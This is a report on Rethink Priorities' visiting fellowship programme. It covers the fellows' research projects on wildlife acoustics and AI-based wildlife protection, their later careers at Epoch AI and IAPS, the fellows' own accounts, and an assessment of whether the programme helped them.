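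McKay's idea is to look for signs of distress or contentment in the sounds wild animals make. An animal's emotional state affects its breathing and the muscles of its throat and mouth, which changes its sounds. Rats, for example, give warning calls at about 22 kilohertz and friendlier social calls at about 50, both too high for people to hear. Researchers could leave microphones in the wild for months, turn the recordings into images of pitch and loudness over time, and train image-recognition software to find these signs.

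The biology is harder than the engineering. Louder, faster calls fairly reliably show that a mammal is agitated, but not whether the experience is good or bad. In a review of mammal research, McKay found only one general sign of a positive state, which was that calls tended to be shorter. Software would also need thousands of accurately labelled recordings, probably tens of thousands, and McKay had not seen a neural network tell apart more than 14 species.

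McKay estimated that the equipment would cost $1,053 per recorder. That seems to include only one of the two $200 memory cards she described; with both, the cost would be $1,253. She considered the project feasible and worthwhile, partly because conservationists could use the same recordings to count species. She also warned that hunters could use the recordings to find animals, and that farming or building companies might manipulate the results to claim that wildlife was doing well.

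Recording technology has since improved. ScienceBlog describes a European project, BioacAI, that is developing devices that can run recognition software themselves in the field. These help establish which species are present, which is easier than finding out how the animals feel. Wild Animal Initiative's *AI is learning to talk to wild animals* discusses the more ambitious hope that decoding animals' signals might change how people treat them. It cites the discovery that humpback whales sing, which led thousands of people to reconsider the moral significance of whales.

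Another study, on whether AI could prevent harmful encounters between people and wildlife, does date from 2022, though its author's role is unconfirmed. One system, IdentiFlight, uses cameras to spot eagles near wind turbines and stop the blades. At a test site, eagle deaths fell by 75 to 89 percent relative to a site without it. The study suggested adapting such technology for bats, since turbines in North America kill an estimated 600,000 to 949,000 bats a year, compared with 140,000 to 679,000 birds.

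It also considered cameras that would detect flocks of starlings and scare them away from crops, so that farmers had less reason to support culling. A prototype cost about $2,245 in parts and detected flocks well, but its developers had not yet connected it to anything to scare the birds. The author wanted to raise interest in the subject and did not yet recommend it as a cost-effective way to help animals.

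## Where the fellows went and what the programme did for them

McKay's career is the easiest to follow because she stayed at RP after it made her a permanent research assistant. By the spring of 2024, Rethink Priorities' *Our Team* listed her as an associate researcher, and Rethink Priorities' *Hannah McKay* gives her title as research analyst. She has since written about rat poison, farmed shrimp and salmon, and the use of AI in fish farming. She went on from the fellowship to a research career, but she almost certainly belonged to the 2021 intake, so she does not count towards the 13.

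Räuker was the first of the known 2022 fellows to move on. In Rethink Priorities' 2022 report on its General Longtermism team, Zhang wrote that Räuker chose to focus on AI governance "after his fellowship was over". Räuker's position during the later survey of AI governance goals is unconfirmed, but RP did not list him among its permanent hires that year.

Cottier went to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. His EA Forum profile, *Ben Cottier*, lists an Epoch study of the cost of training AI systems, dated 1 February 2023, six weeks after RP published his work on the spread of language models. He is now a senior researcher and leads Epoch's project on AI data centres, according to Epoch AI's *Ben Cottier*. In November 2026 he published a report on a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which he estimated had 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest.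 He still counts the diffusion of AI capabilities, the subject of his fellowship project, among his interests.

Kraprayoon changed subject completely and joined the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that grew out of RP's AI governance team. An undated Federation of American Scientists biography, *Jam Kraprayoon*, describes him as a research analyst at IAPS working on how policymakers should respond to new AI capabilities. According to IAPS's *Jam Kraprayoon*, he is now a senior researcher and studies the governance of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

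| Fellow | Team | Known dates of fellowship | Next known post | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Räuker | General Longtermism | February to May 2022 | AI governance research at RP | Unconfirmed |
| Ben Cottier | AI Governance and Strategy | On the team in mid-2022 | Researcher at Epoch by February 2023 | Senior researcher at Epoch AI |
| Emma Williamson | General Longtermism | From September 2022 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
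| Jam Kraprayoon | General Longtermism | From September 2022 | Research analyst at IAPS | Senior researcher at IAPS |
| Joe O'Brien | General Longtermism | From September 2022 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The table lists five of the 13 fellows, only two of whom have a confirmed employer after RP. The names of the other eight are unconfirmed. They may include Olvera and Lintz, whose positions on the AI governance team are unclear.

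Cottier and Kraprayoon are probably not typical. Research institutes put their staff's biographies and publications online, while fellows who joined a company or a government department, or gave up research, are much harder to trace. A fellow who learned that research was a poor fit and chose other work would have gained from the programme without any public sign of it.

Even people with public careers can be hard to connect with the fellowship. Three biographies of Kraprayoon, including Lawfare's *Jam Kraprayoon*, list two other former employers but not the fellowship. Only Zhang's report and RP's publications identify him as a fellow.

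### What became of the teams and the fellowship

RP turned its AI Governance and Strategy team into IAPS in 2023. In *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, RP said the new institute would produce research and quick briefings for decision-makers and strengthen "talent pipelines across the AI governance field". When Wildeford later stepped down as co-chief executive of RP, RP described IAPS as a think tank it sponsored and said he would continue as its chief advisory executive.

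The General Longtermism team, renamed the Existential Security Team, accounted for about a tenth of RP's spending in 2023. By spring 2024 it was no longer on RP's staff list. When a reader asked, RP said that former members of both longtermist teams were working "under a new banner", but did not say where each had gone. Kraprayoon and at least one other member of Zhang's team, Renan Araujo, who had helped build its scoring model, ended up in AI policy at IAPS.

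Rethink Priorities (RP) probably did not run another fellowship on the scale of 2022. At the end of that year it planned to continue the programme or offer some other entry-level position, and thought it might increase the number of places. But in July 2023 it said it had hosted 23 visiting fellows in total. There were nine in 2021 and 13 in 2022, so at most one more could have joined in the first half of 2023, if RP counted the same way each time. No later intake is known.

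Lack of money is the most likely reason. RP lost funding that donors had promised before FTX collapsed, and training was hard to fund even in better times. RP explained in its review of 2022 that training new researchers helped the whole movement, but no single funder benefited enough to pay for it. RP also had less reason to run the programme. One of its purposes was to give staff practice in managing people, and by mid-2023 the Existential Security Team had managers to spare but could not afford new hires.

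IAPS was in a better position to train people. In *Institute for AI Policy Strategy General Support*, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3,011,895 for salaries and other running costs, "including researcher development". IAPS now has its own AI policy fellowship, which Araujo leads, according to IAPS's *Renan Araujo*.

The new fellowship serves a different group. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, ten of them senior fellows. Yvette Bourcicot was a senior US Army official responsible for personnel policy, and Gabriela Ramos led UNESCO's work on an agreement on AI ethics that 194 countries adopted. Randy Chang, by contrast, is a second-year university student. RP mainly looked for future researchers, though it also took people who were changing field, whereas many of the IAPS fellows already work in government, the armed forces or diplomacy.

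### What the fellows of 2021 reported

No 2022 fellow is known to have published an account of what the programme was like. Cottier mentioned his fellowship in his reports and forum profile but did not describe the training or management he received. The available testimony comes from the 2021 programme.

In its summary of the 2021 exit surveys, Rethink Priorities reported that several participants had become more familiar with a particular cause and clearer about which skills to build and which employers to consider. Some were more confident about whether to pursue research. Several received job offers from organisations in the movement, and others continued their studies. RP gave no scores and did not say how many people made each comment, so the summary does not show how common each benefit was.

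During the summer, participants asked for regular check-ins, better onboarding and more chances to exchange knowledge. RP responded by organising seven workshops and presentations. In the exit survey, participants recommended more social contact between teams, more introductions to people outside RP and more conversations about careers.

Lizka Vaintrob, a fellow that summer, gave a fuller description in *Reflection on my time as a Visiting Fellow at Rethink Priorities* (2021). Vaintrob had just finished a degree in mathematics and comparative literature and was used to writing long university papers overnight. Vaintrob's supervisor, Zhang, broke each project into small steps, such as three hours of reading or a rough list of ideas to share for comment, and they set a deadline for each step together. When Vaintrob fell behind, Zhang helped work out why.

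Vaintrob began the programme with about ten friends in effective altruism, all from university, and left with about 25 people to turn to for help. Vaintrob had some mild complaints about a slow computer, too much time spent choosing topics, and occasional stress about being late. The freedom to explore was useful for learning but not for producing finished work.

A second fellow, Tom, who had studied philosophy, politics and economics, listed similar benefits but found the summer harder. Tom found working remotely "super challenging" and felt out of their depth among very able colleagues, especially at first. Tom credited RP with teaching what good research involves, including how to consult experts and show the reasoning behind a conclusion, but was more cautious about claiming to have learned to apply it. The work was sometimes overwhelming, and Tom's manager, Michael, was understanding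 about it.

Both fellows recommended RP, but they had volunteered to write, and RP was hiring at the time. Vaintrob warned that the post was one-sided, and that some RP staff knew about it in advance and were pleased. Vaintrob also suspected that the summer had instilled a liking for that kind of work, which would make a fair judgement harder. Tom had not spoken to anyone at RP before replying. The two accounts are most convincing on concrete matters, such as how Zhang set deadlines or how hard it was to work alone at home.

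RP's staff responded to the complaint about computers straight away. RP already paid up to $2,000 for employees to upgrade their computers, but one staff member conceded that the policy might not suit short-term fellows. Another suggested sending every intern a basic laptop and a good headset at the start. It is unknown whether the 2022 fellows received them.

### Which requests RP met

RP reported in its 2022 review that it had improved onboarding for new hires, though it did not mention fellows specifically. It also hired Melissa Guzikowski to oversee training and manager development, which addressed a request from the 2021 managers. Vaintrob believed that managers had already taken a course before that summer, so the hire probably expanded existing support.

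In September 2022, the month Williamson, Kraprayoon and O'Brien started, RP held a retreat for all its staff in Washington, DC, and members of its AI governance team ran their retreat for AI strategists. Either event would have been a good way for fellows to meet colleagues or future employers. But RP did not publish attendance lists, and Räuker's fellowship had ended months earlier. There is no evidence on whether fellows got the career conversations they had asked for.

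RP did only part of what its managers wanted on goals. It named two aims for the 2022 programme but did not say how much weight to give each, so a manager with a struggling fellow and a report to finish would still have had to decide which mattered more.

### Whether the programme made the difference

At the end of 2022, RP wrote that after a fellowship "many go on to high-impact jobs at RP or other EA organizations". At least three of that year's fellows had only recently started, so the claim must have been based mostly on the 2021 group. In mid-2023 RP named some destinations, including Open Philanthropy, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. At least one former fellow had gone into elected state government in the US.

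These successes support the claim that some fellows found the sort of job RP had in mind, but not that "many" did, because RP did not say how many people went to each employer. RP also used its own idea of high impact, by which almost any job at an organisation in the movement seems to qualify.

Even if the fellows went on to good careers, that would not show that the fellowship was the cause. RP chose them from many applicants by testing their research ability, which later employers were also looking for. Before the fellowship, Kraprayoon had earned a master's degree from Oxford and been a manager at the Effective Institutions Project, and Cottier had earned a master's degree in AI and worked as a software engineer. Both might well have found good jobs without RP.

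There is some reason to think that RP helped them, though, because it had close ties with both of their later employers. It launched IAPS, and in 2022 it became Epoch's fiscal sponsor, providing the legal and administrative base for a project run by other people. RP also supported Epoch's first hiring round. A fellow on the AI governance team, which was advising Epoch at the time, would have been in a good position to hear about Epoch's work and become known there. Vaintrob's growing list of contacts suggests that the 2021 programme worked in a similar way. The evidence that the programme expanded fellows' networks is therefore better than the evidence that it improved their ability, but neither Cottier nor Kraprayoon has explained publicly how he got his next job.

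The best comparison would be with people who almost became fellows. RP said that every year it turned away many well-qualified applicants it would have liked to hire, mostly for lack of money. Two years later, it could have asked the fellows and the strongest rejected applicants what they were doing. With only 13 fellows, this would detect only a large difference, but it would remove much of the selection bias. RP is not known to have tried it.

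An RP staff member proposed a simpler method in the November 2021 question-and-answer session. At the start, an organisation would ask fellows how clear their career plans were and ask managers how good they thought they were at managing, then ask both groups the same questions at the end. An exit survey alone depends on people accurately remembering how they felt months before.

Three summer programmes on existential risk, based at Stanford, in Switzerland and at Cambridge, tried this in 2022. They lasted eight to ten weeks and had a total of 78 participants, whom the organisers surveyed at the beginning, middle and end. Fifty answered the last survey, but the organisers could match only 25 of them with their answers to the first, partly because many people had skipped a survey.

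Participants began the fellowship thinking, on average, that they had about an 80 percent chance of spending at least five years in work closely related to existential risk. That figure did not measurably rise. On average, they also did not become more comfortable with the idea of a research project lasting a year or more. Many gained a little confidence, but a few lost a lot. Yet they rated their gain in research skills at 5.7 out of 10, where 5 meant the gain they would expect from an academic internship of the same length. They may have learned a good deal and also discovered how difficult research is, or they may have overestimated what they had learned. Ratings by their mentors would have helped show which explanation was right.

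The flat result on careers may be due more to who got in than to the teaching. People who are already 80 percent sure have little room to become surer. The Swiss programme deliberately accepted some people who knew less about the subject, and their expectations changed more, in both directions. At a separate University of Chicago programme, where about two-thirds of the participants were new to the field or to effective altruism, the organiser saw a dramatic rise in how important participants thought the work was. If RP chose people who were already committed and skilled, a survey of its fellows might likewise have found little change, even if the posts were useful in other ways.

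The survey is also relevant to Tom's complaint about working remotely. Fully remote participants finished with about four people they would feel comfortable asking for a career favour, while those who spent at least some time together in person had about ten. Meeting in person for part of the programme brought most of the benefit. RP's fellows worked remotely, but they spent three to five months on teams with permanent staff, so they may have made more contacts than the remote summer students.

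In its review of 2022, RP said it would evaluate in 2023 how well its longtermism department had served as a talent pipeline. It does not appear to have published this evaluation. In mid-2023 RP acknowledged that it had shared less of its internal tracking of results than planned, and blamed a lack of time. Its short list of former fellows' employers, published that summer, is the closest thing to an evaluation that it has made public.
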